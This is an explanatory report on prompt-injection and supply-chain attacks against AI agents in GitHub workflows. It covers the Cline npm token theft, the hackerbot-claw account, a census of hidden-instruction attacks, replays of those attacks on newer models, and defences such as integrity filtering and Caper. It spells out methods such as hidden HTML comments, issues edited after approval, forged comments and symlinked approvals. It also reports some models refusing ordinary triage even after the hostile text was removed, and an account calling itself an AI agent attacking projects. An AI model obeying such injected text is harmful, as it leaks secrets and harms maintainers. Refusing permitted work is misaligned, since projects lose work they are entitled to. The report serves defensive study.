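Cline's maintainers had limited the triage agent's access to the repository, and the only valuable secret it could reach directly was an Anthropic API key. But the agent shared a cache with a workflow that had much more valuable secrets. The attack had also become easier a month before Cline installed the agent. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared overfull caches only once a day. It then began clearing them immediately, which let an attacker replace the cached files within minutes.

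adnanthekhan tested the beginning of this chain on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude installed the package in every attempt. That was a demonstration. Somebody else attacked Cline itself.

The researcher had reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without getting a useful reply. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed in an unusual way that matched the traces left by Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool that adnanthekhan had published. On 9 February the researcher made the weakness public. Cline removed the triage workflow the same day and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

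On 10 February an anonymous person e-mailed adnanthekhan, claiming to hold working credentials for Cline. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old credentials. On 17 February someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The attacker had changed only the installation script, which now also installed OpenClaw. Cline deprecated that version about eight hours later and revoked the correct token.

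The package was downloaded about 4,000 times in that period, according to figures from grith in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). This doesn't establish that 4,000 developer machines were compromised, because one developer can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. The attack could also have done more harm. As one LWN reader pointed out, OpenClaw does nothing until someone configures it with keys for a model, whereas the same installation script could have delivered an infostealer.

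The token theft and the unauthorised release are certain. The agent's role is probable, but less certain than many accounts suggest. grith states as fact that the attacker obtained the token through an issue title. adnanthekhan calls the original route unclear, with the triage agent as the most obvious possibility, but later treats the case as a real example of an agent providing the entry point. The post does not identify an issue that someone used against Cline. If the agent was the entry point, it installed a package named in an issue's title, and no one attached an archive.

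### hackerbot-claw and other attacks on workflows

Ten days after the bad Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public projects. It claimed to be an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper of Datadog, counts 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments from the account in nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March 2026. Datadog sells monitoring and security software and was one of the targets.

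*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the account used five techniques, ran code in several targets and stole a token with write access from one of GitHub's most popular repositories. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) is a high-severity warning to open-source maintainers from the Open Source Security Foundation. The weaknesses were mostly ordinary workflow mistakes. *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* (Genkin, 2026) lists unsafe triggers, unchecked input, commands assembled from outside text, and tokens with too much access. An attacker can exploit all of these in a project that uses no AI.

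The hackerbot-claw account tried both kinds of attack on Datadog within a few hours. At 5:26 UTC on 27 February, it opened a pull request in Datadog's scanner for infrastructure settings, with a command hidden in the name of a documentation file. A workflow pasted the names of changed files into a shell script, which would run the command. The first attempt failed. The second, 18 minutes later, worked, and within about two minutes the attacker had added a new branch to Datadog's repository.

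The branch contained only a harmless change. Datadog's rules prevented the workflow from altering the main branch or release tags, and Hamsen and colleagues found no important secrets at risk. Datadog merged a fix the same day.

At about 7:28 the account opened two issues in the repository for Datadog's main monitoring program, where a triage agent assigned new issues to teams. One contained instructions for the agent to label every open issue, and the other contained instructions to change the file that lists who is responsible for the code. The text referred to defensive wording in the agent's prompt, so the attacker had evidently studied the workflow. The agent identified both attempts and did its normal work.

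The attack on an ordinary script succeeded and the attacks on the language model failed. These few attacks don't show which is generally safer, especially since both issues openly ordered the agent to ignore its instructions. The issues also asked it to write a fun story about hackerbot-claw, which makes the account look partly like a publicity exercise. The account called itself a security research agent, but the stolen token was real and the targets had not agreed to take part.

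A larger campaign followed, which the security company Wiz calls prt-scan. 三木 (2026), in *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も*, describes more than 500 malicious pull requests sent from six accounts, starting on 11 March. One account sent at least 475 of them in 26 hours. The pull requests exploited a GitHub trigger that can run a workflow with the project's own permissions when an outsider proposes a change, without waiting for approval. Wiz put the success rate below 10%, which still allows almost 50 successful attacks. It believes the attackers used AI to adapt their attempts to different projects. The victims did not need to be running an agent.

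Attackers with stolen accounts have reached far more projects. In November 2026 the security company Aikido found 4,837 compromised accounts that had opened test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026). Malware ran in more than 1,800 of those repositories and stole secrets. The attacker usually reversed the change within a minute and deleted the record of the run, so many owners would have found little to investigate. A month earlier, in a campaign called GhostAction, attackers planted an infostealer disguised as a font in 94 compromised repositories. The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026) reports that the editor VS Code triggered it.

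An attacker who has write access doesn't have to persuade a maintainer or an agent to accept a file. This may be one reason criminals have put so much effort into stealing accounts. It also means a defence aimed only at strangers' posts would have missed these two campaigns.

### How common attacks on agents are

The best available count of attacks on agents comes from a November 2026 study by Nakibly and Babo. Its main result is that such attacks are rare. Both researchers work for Radware, and Nakibly is also at the Technion, an Israeli university. Radware sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but a finding that attacks are common would probably have served that interest better. The researchers published all their findings and their detection tool, so others can check the work.

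Researchers examined about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden in HTML comments. About 4.9 million contained hidden text, nearly all of it innocent. The researchers used two language models in sequence to narrow these to 13,141 candidates. They then removed text that GitHub had copied from the projects' own templates, which left 5,251 items for people to review individually. Of these, 2,281 contained hidden text meant for AI systems, and 43 were attacks.

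An item counted as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests. The second model had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but the human reviewers agreed on only 32. They found the other 11 among items that the model had classified as mere attempts to steer what an agent writes.

The researchers' access to issues, pull requests and comments was uneven:

| Type of post | What the researchers could examine | Attacks |
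|---|---|---|
| Issues | Every new public issue from June to September 2026, and a partial archive from August 2025 to May 2026 | 39 |
| Pull requests | Every new public pull request from June to September 2026, and a partial archive that lacks descriptions after 9 October 2025 | 4 |
| Comments and reviews | A partial archive from August 2025 to August 2026 | 0 |

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. In 19, the attacker tried to steal secrets; in 16, to use the agent for some other purpose; and in eight, to falsify its decision, for example by having it approve an issue it should have held back. Eleven of the attacks came from one account, which posted the same issue in 11 of its own repositories on one day, with instructions for any agent working on it to star the owner's projects and so make them look more popular.

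The remaining attackers were more selective. Of all 43 attacks, 19 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the workflow. One issue in Google's Gemini CLI project looked like a normal bug report about API keys. Its hidden text told the project's duplicate-checking agent to disguise the workflow's access token and copy it to a place where a later step might publish it.

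The attackers were seldom new to GitHub. Among the accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years. Some attackers may have been researchers looking for a reward, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that their code has run. Nakibly and Babo counted these attacks because such services can receive real secrets. They excluded 11 tests that were clearly labelled or otherwise harmless.

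Most of the posts remained available to agents long afterwards. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online with the hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the post. The study can't show how many of the attacks worked, but when the researchers replayed them offline, one of five models followed the instructions in some of them.

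The count covers only hidden text, so it leaves out anything an attacker writes openly. The method used against Cline, for example, relied on an issue title, which is always visible. The two issues that hackerbot-claw sent to Datadog are also missing from the list of 43, and their instructions were not in HTML comments. The researchers removed another 30 posts that attacked workflows through shell commands and involved no agent.

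The zero result for comments is particularly weak evidence. For August 2026, the archive that supplied the comments held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own complete collection. If its coverage of comments was similar, the researchers never examined most comments.

A disguised fix would probably escape the count even with complete coverage, because the attacker wants the maintainer or the agent to see the offer of a file and has no need to hide it. The hidden text in the issues and pull requests that Nakibly and Babo quote contains instructions for agents to run commands, change labels or write code, but no offers of an archive. The 29,000 fake fixes of 2024 were visible comments addressed to people. If someone repeated that campaign today and agents began downloading the archives, this method would still detect no attacks.

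## Relying on the model or a person to recognise a bad file

A defence based on recognition still lets strangers post files and agents read them, so protection depends on how well the model, scanner or person can spot the hostile ones.

### Why recognition is attractive

A model or person who judges files well blocks only the harmful ones. They could accept a photograph that reproduces a crash and refuse a harmful program posted with it, whereas a ban on strangers' files would block both.

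Judgement can also cope with new lures. An attacker can easily change a file's name, contents and address to get past a fixed list, but making an offer like the fake fixes of 2024 seem sensible is harder. Models already show some of this judgement. Cursor refused the suspicious command in NVIDIA's test, and Datadog's triage agent identified both of hackerbot-claw's attempts to redirect it.

Models also seem to be improving. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes tests from 2025 in which text in a public issue misled GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 into doing something quite different from what the user asked. In one test, the user only wanted to know what an issue said, and the agent sent the user's GitHub token to an outside website. The models often ignored a malicious instruction at first, so the researcher had to make it more persuasive, for example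 by imitating Copilot's own system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained against such attacks, but the researcher could still trick it reliably.

A year later, The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reported that defences against instructions hidden in ordinary data now worked well. GitHub says it may eventually be able to ask users for fewer confirmations as models improve.

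### Real attacks replayed on newer models

Nakibly and Babo tested this with the 43 attacks from their census. They gave five models the title and raw text of each post, plus a short system prompt for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. Each model could ask to run shell commands, read files, add labels and post comments. The tools were mock-ups, so the researchers could record these requests without carrying them out.

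They ran every post twice, once as written and once with the HTML comments removed, for a total of 430 runs. An attack counted as successful only if the model did what the hidden text said and did not do the same thing when that text was removed. The table shows the results for the 43 posts as written.

| Model | Followed the hidden text | Returned no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
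| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed 19% of the attacks, one of them only in part. In one case it contacted the attacker's web address and printed the machine's environment variables. In four others it applied the labels the attacker wanted. Seven of its eight failures involved attacks on triage agents. This matters because triage agents run on every new issue, and projects tend to choose small, fast models for them.

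The other four models never complied, but Opus returned nothing for about half the posts and Sonnet for more than a third. That stops the attack but leaves the issue unsorted. A few of these refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, so the visible part of the post was apparently enough to cause those refusals. GPT-5.6 Terra answered every time but mentioned the attack in only three cases, so a maintainer would usually not have learned that the post was hostile.

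Zero successes in 43 attempts is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be a few per cent. The attempts were not independent, since 11 were copies of one issue. Each model gave only one response, so the researchers could judge a longer attack only by its first step. Unlike the GitHub researcher in 2025, the attackers had not tuned their text to these particular models. Most importantly, the replay tests whether a model obeys hidden orders, not whether it would run a program that a stranger openly offers as a fix.

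### The same model in different tools

A model's resistance also depends on the product around it. In July 2026 the ASSET Research Group, an academic team, demonstrated Ghostcommit, an attack meant to make a coding agent leak a project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords and keys.

The researchers first put the hostile instruction in a pull request in plain words, and two AI code reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately flagged it as a severe problem, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*. The researchers then put the hostile instructions in an image in the project. They added a harmless-looking entry to AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, which told the agent to work out a build setting from that image. An agent could follow the hostile instructions much later,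 while doing an unrelated task for a user who had never seen the pull request.

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the same Sonnet model leaked the secrets when it ran in Cursor and in Google's Antigravity, but refused in Claude Code. The tools give the model different standing instructions and different ways of reading files, and any of these differences could explain the result. A maintainer therefore can't assume that a resistance figure for a model holds for a product built on it. The replay's results may not hold for these products either, because the researchers wrote their own system prompts.

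### Bug reports that ask for a harmful repair

An ordinary-looking bug report may be enough to lead an agent to write a harmful change itself, without any hidden text or file from the attacker. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, using private copies of five well-known Python projects, including Django and Flask. They used a small open model to generate 51 bug reports in the style of a hurried, slightly annoyed developer, then gave them to SWE-agent, an open-source repair agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.

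According to one report, a check added in a recent Django security fix was rejecting legitimate web pages with long tags. The report named the vulnerability that the fix had closed and included a request to remove the check, which SWE-agent did. The request was plausible because security fixes do sometimes break legitimate uses, and a real user might have written nearly the same report.

SWE-agent produced a patch for each of the 51 reports, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted. The table also shows how many reports the best advance filter caught and how many patches GitHub Copilot made any security comment on during review.

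| Aim of the report | Reports | Attacker succeeded | Best filter flagged | Copilot commented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Insert insecure code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Add test code that leaks secrets or runs commands in CI | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Waste effort on a realistic but pointless bug | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Make the agent do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
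| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 30 |

The last two kinds waste time and money but do not leave a project insecure. For the other kinds, the attacker succeeded with 33 of 38 reports, or 87%.

The filters built for AI security did worst. Two versions of Meta's PromptGuard flagged three reports between them, Meta's LlamaGuard flagged none, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five. These filters look for prompt injections, jailbreaks or plainly harmful requests, but most of the reports only described a bug and suggested a repair. OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model given a short prompt asking it to report anything suspicious or problematic, did best and caught 47% of the reports.

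Checks on the finished patches also missed attacks. CodeQL, a scanner that searches source code for known kinds of vulnerability, flagged none of the patches. The projects' own tests showed no new failures for 35 of the 51 patches, including all ten that attacked the CI system. Copilot did much better, but it marked only one of its security comments as high-confidence. Some of the others were in a section that the reader has to open, and a person still had to read the comments and decide whether the patch was malicious. The best filter and Copilot together caught 35 of the 51 attacks.

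The costs also favour the attacker, who can afford to try thousands of variations. Generating a report cost about $0.0003, checking it with o4-mini about $0.0027, and running the repair agent about $0.87, so a project could easily afford the check.

These results are for models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The Django report would still be difficult, though, because refusing it requires a model to weigh a user's complaint against the reason for the original fix. That is a judgement about the project rather than about whether the text looks like an attack.

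### When there is little to see

Better judgement helps only if the model has evidence of an attack. It gets little from reading a compiled program, or a project like 0DIN's that fetches its final command at run time.

The problem also affects ordinary commands. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a project. The agent proposes the same standard command in two folders. In one, the build settings make the command delete only files that the next build will recreate, but in the other they make it delete the source code and the project's history. Anyone who judges the command by its wording alone can't tell the two cases apart.

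An attacker can also falsify what the model reads. Researchers from Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft call this agent data injection, according to The Hacker News. When an agent reads a GitHub thread, the software marks off each comment and its author with punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets. An ordinary program reads these marks by strict rules, but a language model has to infer where one comment ends and the next begins. If an attacker puts similar marks inside a comment, the model may read part of it as a separate comment from a maintainer. The marks do not have to be correct, and in some tests a dollar sign was enough.

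In an attack very close to a disguised fix, a developer asks Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI to apply the maintainer's fix from a thread, and the agent proposes the attacker's command instead. The thread contains no order to abandon the task, so training a model to spot such orders doesn't help it detect this attack. In another version, the attacker forges the record of a safety check that the agent never ran, and the agent relies on the false result when it reviews a pull request. Both attacks still required the developer's approval.

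An agent could stop most of these attacks by refusing everything it cannot read or verify. This would exclude a whole class of files, including useful ones, rather than recognise the bad ones.

### What a person is asked to approve

Many tools leave the final decision to the user. GitHub calls user confirmation the primary defence against prompt injection in VS Code. The editor requires approval for sensitive actions such as installing an extension, but lets the agent read files without it, because approving every step would be tedious.

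The user can make a good decision only if the approval request describes the action correctly. In July 2026 the security company Wiz published GhostApproval, an attack that exploits symbolic links, which are files that point to another location on the disk. A project's setup notes include an instruction for the agent to add a line to what looks like a local settings file (The Hacker News, *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code*, 2026). The file is a link to the list of keys that can log in to the developer's computer, and the line is the attacker's key.

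Wiz found the flaw in six coding tools. In Claude Code, the model identified in its reasoning that a similar link led to a different file, but the approval box showed only the harmless one. The person deciding whether to approve therefore did not have this information. There is no sign that anyone has used the method in a real attack.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their tools. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released fixes when Wiz published. Anthropic disputed that this was a vulnerability, because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and then approved the edit. That argument is reasonable when the approval box shows what the edit will change, but weak when the box gives the wrong file name, because the developer then approved a different edit. Anthropic also said it had added a warning about symbolic links in early February, before it received Wiz's report,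 and current versions show it.

Some coding agents change a file before the user can approve the edit. Windsurf wrote the change to disk before it displayed the accept and reject buttons, and Augment showed no prompt at all. In 2025, GitHub found the same weakness in VS Code, where Copilot's edits took effect immediately and the user could then keep or undo them. GitHub's researcher used an issue to make Copilot change a setting that specified a helper program, and VS Code ran the attacker's chosen program before the user could respond. VS Code has since stopped the agent from editing files outside the project folder.

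Showing the agent's reasoning doesn't necessarily solve this. In the attacks with forged comments, the coding tools displayed their reasoning, but it was based on the false author and the false check. A developer who read it carefully would have found a sensible explanation for running the command.

Frequent permission requests also cause approval fatigue, where users pay less attention to each request. An agent may ask dozens of times in a working day, nearly always for something harmless, so users get used to saying yes and find that reading each request delays their work. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

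A high approval rate is often a sign of trouble, but it doesn't prove that people are careless. If nearly all requests are harmless, a careful user will also approve nearly all of them. The overall rate doesn't show how often people approve harmful requests, which is what matters.

People can be good at recognising hostile input when they have the time and the right material. In the study by Przymus and colleagues, an experienced developer and a security specialist examined the hostile bug reports. The reports looked plausible at first glance, but the researchers concluded that a person who investigated further could stop most of them. A developer who gets a one-line request in the middle of another task lacks that time and material.

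### Judging a command by its effects

Wu and colleagues tried to give the approver better evidence. Their system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's working environment, then runs the proposed command in a sandbox with no network access. It records which files the program reads or changes, what it prints and which addresses it tries to contact. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the results. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why, so that it can try another way.

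The experiments measure how much difference the evidence makes, but not human judgement, because no people took part as approvers. For one test the researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. They hid the harmful code in a script, a build file, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, so refusing to run the command in that version was a mistake.

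| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | none |
| The request, the command and the earlier conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects observed by Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the approver prevented much of the harm by blocking commands indiscriminately, including most of the harmless ones. Only 4.2% of tasks with compiled programs ended in harm, compared with 26.9% of those with build files, perhaps because the approver tended to block programs it couldn't read. The observed effects did not lower the 4.2% rate, but across all the tasks they let the approver distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones.

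Claude Code's automatic permission system, which judges a command from the visible transcript, allowed harm in 62.7% of these tasks. Replacing it with Caper, while keeping the same agent and approving model, reduced the figure to 6.9%. On SABER, a broader set of 682 tasks that includes leaked credentials and weakened security settings, the same replacement reduced the rate of harm only from 14.8% to 10.0%.

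The approving model was GPT-5.6 Luna, which also followed 19% of the attacks in the replay. The two tests are very different, but a fairly weak model can evidently be a useful judge when it has a clear account of what a program did. Caper's sandbox added only about half a second to each approved command, and the total model cost rose only from $0.017 to $0.019 per task.

In its tests, Caper did not face an attacker who knew about it. Wu and colleagues warn that a hostile program could detect the sandbox and behave well there, wait until a later run to do harm, or print text designed to mislead the approving model. A disguised fix could use any of these methods. Caper also has to run the stranger's program before judging it, so the sandbox must be strong enough to contain a malicious one.

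## Keeping outsiders' files and text away from the agent

An agent can't follow instructions it never receives or run a file it never downloads, so exclusion uses ordinary software to decide what reaches the agent before the model reads anything. The software bases this decision on facts such as who wrote a comment.

### A check that needs no judgement

The software applies the same rule to every post, however persuasive the text, so it protects a small, cheap model as well as a large one. In the replay of 43 real attacks, removing the HTML comments kept the hidden instructions from all five models, including the one that had followed some of them. The software can also block a stranger's compiled program without analyzing it.

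GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a post from GitHub's research group, compares integrity filtering with filters that look for bad content. Attackers learn to evade content filters by rephrasing their text, splitting it across several fields or surrounding it with harmless material. Maintainers then have to keep deciding how many legitimate posts they are willing to block. Integrity filtering depends on the author's relationship to the project, which a stranger can't change by rewording a comment.

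However, an author's standing is only a proxy for whether the content is safe. The software also has to check that standing correctly, and researchers have found several checks that failed.

### Default settings

The main products exclude some material by default. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets maintainers describe a recurring task for an agent to carry out. Claude Code Action and Codex Action run Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents on a CI runner.

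| Product | Default | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Starts only for people with write access; never receives outsiders' comments or HTML comments | Can let outsiders' posts start automations |
| Agentic Workflows | On public repositories, receives only merged material and posts from owners, members and collaborators; on private ones, has no filter | Can raise or lower the level of trust required |
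| Claude Code Action | Starts only for people with write access; removes several kinds of hidden text | Can admit named people or everyone; can limit comments to named authors |
| Codex Action | Starts only for people with write access | Can admit named people and bots |

OpenAI's *Security* calls limiting who can run the workflow one of the most fundamental protections, and advises caution about adding anyone to the list.

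Google has used a similar rule in at least one of its own projects, the Agent Development Kit. Pillar Security examined the project's repository and found that only highly privileged users could trigger its agent commands. The agents that ran those commands could act only through a set of GitHub tools. The maintainers also used a separate agent to sort pull requests, which strangers can open.

### Who can start the agent

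An agent that anyone can start gives strangers a way to use its permissions. Microsoft (2026) found someone testing instructions placed in an HTML comment in an issue on a fork of a large documentation project. Every new issue started an agent that could search the repository, read its files and open pull requests. Microsoft believes the person was trying out attacks before disclosing them or using them elsewhere.

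A rule about who can start the agent prevents this if the software enforces it before the agent starts. GitHub's *Example* describes such a check in Agentic Workflows. It reads the author association from the event that would start the run and can skip the run, so the model has no part in the decision.

Anthropic says the GitHub app for Claude Code Action can change a project's files, issues and pull requests. The action therefore checks that whoever starts it has write access. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a serious mistake in that check. The code looked up people's permissions but accepted every GitHub App, an automated account that a developer registers to work with repositories.

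That was unsafe because anyone can create an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to open an issue in any public project, even if that project's administrators never connected the app. The issue could then start an agent that was supposed to ignore strangers. One of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a person, but the mode used for automatic tasks such as triage did not.

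RyotaK showed that an issue written to look like an error message could then make Claude reveal credentials with write access to the repository. Anthropic's own repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action and reached the projects that depended on it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing GitHub Apps by default.

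An owner can also switch the protection off with a setting that admits people without write access. Anthropic's documentation describes this setting as risky and recommends it only for agents with extremely limited permissions, such as those that label issues. But Anthropic's example triage workflow admitted everyone, and many projects inherited its configuration. RyotaK advises against the setting even for labelling, because the agent still holds an Anthropic API key, and permission to edit issues lets an attacker change what another agent will read.

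### Whose words the agent reads

Someone with write access may start an agent on an issue written by an outsider, so the project also needs a rule about what content the agent can read. Copilot's rule about outsiders covers comments but not the assigned issue itself.

Agentic Workflows can filter issues, pull requests and comments alike. GitHub calls this integrity filtering, and sorts each item into one of five levels:

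| Level | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and changes in the main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Posts by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from within a public project; everything in a private repository |
| Unapproved | Posts by contributors, including first-time contributors |
| None | Posts by people with no association with the project |
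| Blocked | Posts by accounts that the maintainers have banned |

The maintainer chooses the lowest acceptable level. A gateway between the agent and GitHub removes anything below it and logs the removal. On a public repository the minimum is "approved" unless the maintainer changes it, so having one spelling correction accepted is not enough to get a contributor's next comment past the gateway.

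GitHub Next based the filter on decentralised information flow control, a formal method for tracking where data came from and how far to trust it. Each item carries a set of integrity tags (I), and each agent has a minimum set (M). The agent can read an item only if the item has every tag in the agent's minimum set (M ⊆ I). The code that compares the sets does not depend on what the tags mean, so it can stay small. A separate GitHub-specific component assigns the tags, and a mistake there would still let the wrong item through.

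The same method can track secrecy, but the system did not yet use those tags to block leaks between repositories when GitHub Next described it. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes GitLost, a demonstration that Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. In it, a public issue steered an Agentic Workflow that could read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. Aident recommends both limiting the agent to the current repository and requiring approved content.

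Maintainers need exceptions because they may want the agent to fix a bug that a stranger reported. They can list trusted users or choose a label that raises an individual issue to the approved level. If they enable reactions, a thumbs-up from a trusted member has the same effect as the label.

GitHub's rule for reactions depends on who reacted, but its rule for labels depends only on whether the item has the label, regardless of who added it. In the replay, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes added the labels that attackers wanted. If a triage agent can add the approval label, an attacker who misleads it might get an issue approved for a second, more powerful agent. A project should therefore prevent its agents from adding that label.

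Triage agents are also the hardest to protect with an author filter. GitHub Next suggests the "unapproved" level for them, which lets regular contributors' issues through and excludes anonymous first-time accounts. But many people who report bugs have never contributed to the project, so the filter would block their reports. Lowering the level to "none" would let those reports through, but it would also let attackers' issues through.

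### Text that people cannot see

Removing hidden text does little harm, because honest reporters rarely need to send the agent a message that the maintainer can't see. Claude Code Action removes HTML comments, image descriptions and hidden HTML attributes, but Anthropic warns that attackers may find new methods and recommends that people read the raw text.

But the software has to know every place where text can be hidden. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM researchers in 2025 tested a proprietary assistant that helped developers find and fix bugs reported on GitHub. When a developer added a tag to an issue, the assistant read the issue's raw text and all the comments. The researchers hid instructions in a link written in Markdown, the simple notation GitHub uses for formatting. The link had no visible wording,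 so the developer saw only blank space where the assistant received the full instructions.

Those instructions could lead the assistant to run commands the attacker chose. The assistant had a list of permitted commands, but some of them could start other programs through little-known options. The researchers obtained a reverse shell on the machine hosting the assistant, and from there could reach stored copies of other customers' repositories.

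The development team had treated the tag as the user's consent to anything the assistant did, even though GitHub did not display the instructions. Eykholt and colleagues reported their findings to the developers but do not describe a specific fix.

A filter that deletes HTML comments would not have stopped this attack, just as GitHub's filter did not stop Trail of Bits' attack. A safer method would build the model's input from the text that GitHub displays and add link addresses only where the task requires them. The agent would lose some information, but a maintainer could see nearly everything it received.

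Even that would not remove false information from visible text. The IBM researchers also gave the assistant invented error messages that did not match the project's code. The assistant often relied on the issue rather than the code, and the researchers could instruct it to change its own copy of the project to match the false report. These changes then affected the fix it proposed.

### Attachments and outside links

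Author filters and text filters do not examine the type of an attached file. The protections GitHub lists for Copilot cloud agent do not include a quarantine for attachments. When the integrity filter removes a comment, it also removes any attachment link in that comment. Once a maintainer approves the comment, the agent receives the link too, even though the maintainer may never have opened the file.

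A project that wants separate rules for files would have to add them. Before the agent starts, a small program could replace each attachment link with a note of the file's name, type and size, and move the file to storage the agent can't reach. It could treat links to outside sites the same way. The agent would still know a file exists and could ask for it, but a maintainer would decide whether to release it.

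The rule can depend on whether a file is offered as a fix or as a way to reproduce a bug. Maintainers can refuse any fix that comes as a compiled program or password-protected archive. This would have kept the fake fixes of 2024 away from agents, even if nobody recognised the malware as Lumma Stealer. Maintainers should be less quick to refuse files that reproduce a bug. In the image library example, a maintainer might release the photograph but leave the reporter's script in quarantine and write a new one.

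Automatically cleaning a file submitted to reproduce a bug may make it safe but also stop it from reproducing the bug. For example, a program could open a photograph and save it again to remove anything unexpected, but the unexpected part may be what causes the crash.

The rule also has to cover every way the agent can reach the file. If the software removes a link from the prompt but the agent can open the issue's web page, the agent can find the link there. Agentic Workflows partly deals with this by applying its integrity filter to the agent's GitHub tools and to GitHub's command-line program.

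### When the text changes after approval

A maintainer can read an issue carefully and approve it, and the agent can still receive something else. adnanthekhan, in *Copilot or Coconspirator*, describes an attack of this kind on Copilot's coding agent, reported to GitHub two days after its release in May 2025:

1. The attacker opens an issue with a reasonable feature request.
2. The maintainer reads the issue and assigns it to Copilot.
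3. In the seconds before Copilot reads it, the attacker edits the issue to include extra instructions inside a web address.
4. The attacker restores the original text and deletes the record of the edit.

The attacker added the instructions after the maintainer assigned the issue, so checking the raw text beforehand would not have revealed them. They told Copilot to add a workflow that would pass the project's secrets to the attacker's code. GitHub required a maintainer to approve any workflow run that Copilot triggered, but this rule did not cover runs triggered by people. The attacker could therefore start the new workflow without approval by opening a pull request against Copilot's branch.

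Within two days of the report, GitHub stopped pull requests from triggering the workflow in this way. In July 2025 it fixed the gap between approval and reading. adnanthekhan had sent GitHub a second report about related behaviour, whose details are still private, and found on 2 December that the vulnerability was still present.

RyotaK found a similar gap in Claude Code Action. An attacker could trick a triage agent into revealing a token with permission to edit issues, then wait for a maintainer to write an issue for Claude and change it before Claude read it. Claude would treat the text as the maintainer's because the maintainer's account had created the issue. Anthropic changed the action to ignore issues and comments edited after the event that triggered it.

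This fix depends on the software having the correct time for that event. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, published by the security company CodeAnt AI, describes how to change the recorded time. In its example, a maintainer adds a label at 10:01 to start the agent. At 10:02, a collaborator with GitHub's triage role, who can manage labels but can't change code or start the agent, posts a comment. At 10:03, the same collaborator removes the label and adds it again.

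The action correctly checked the maintainer's permission, but for the start time it used the latest time anyone had added the label. That was 10:03, so it accepted the 10:02 comment as having come before the start. In CodeAnt AI's test, the maintainer's task for Claude was to copy an approval value from the thread into a file. The collaborator's comment gave a false value, which Claude saved to the file before pushing the change to a test repository.

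The comment contained no instructions for a model to detect. The attack needed a collaborator with the triage role, a suitable task and good timing, so a stranger could not have carried it out. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity on 13 August 2026, and no fixed version had been confirmed by 24 August.

Jha recommends tying the permission check and the time limit to the same event. A project could go further by copying the text at the moment of approval and giving the agent only that copy. Linked files need the same precaution because the owner of an outside site can replace a harmless archive after the maintainer has checked it. The project could keep its own copy of the checked archive, or it could record the archive's hash (a short value calculated from its contents) and reject any file whose hash does not match.

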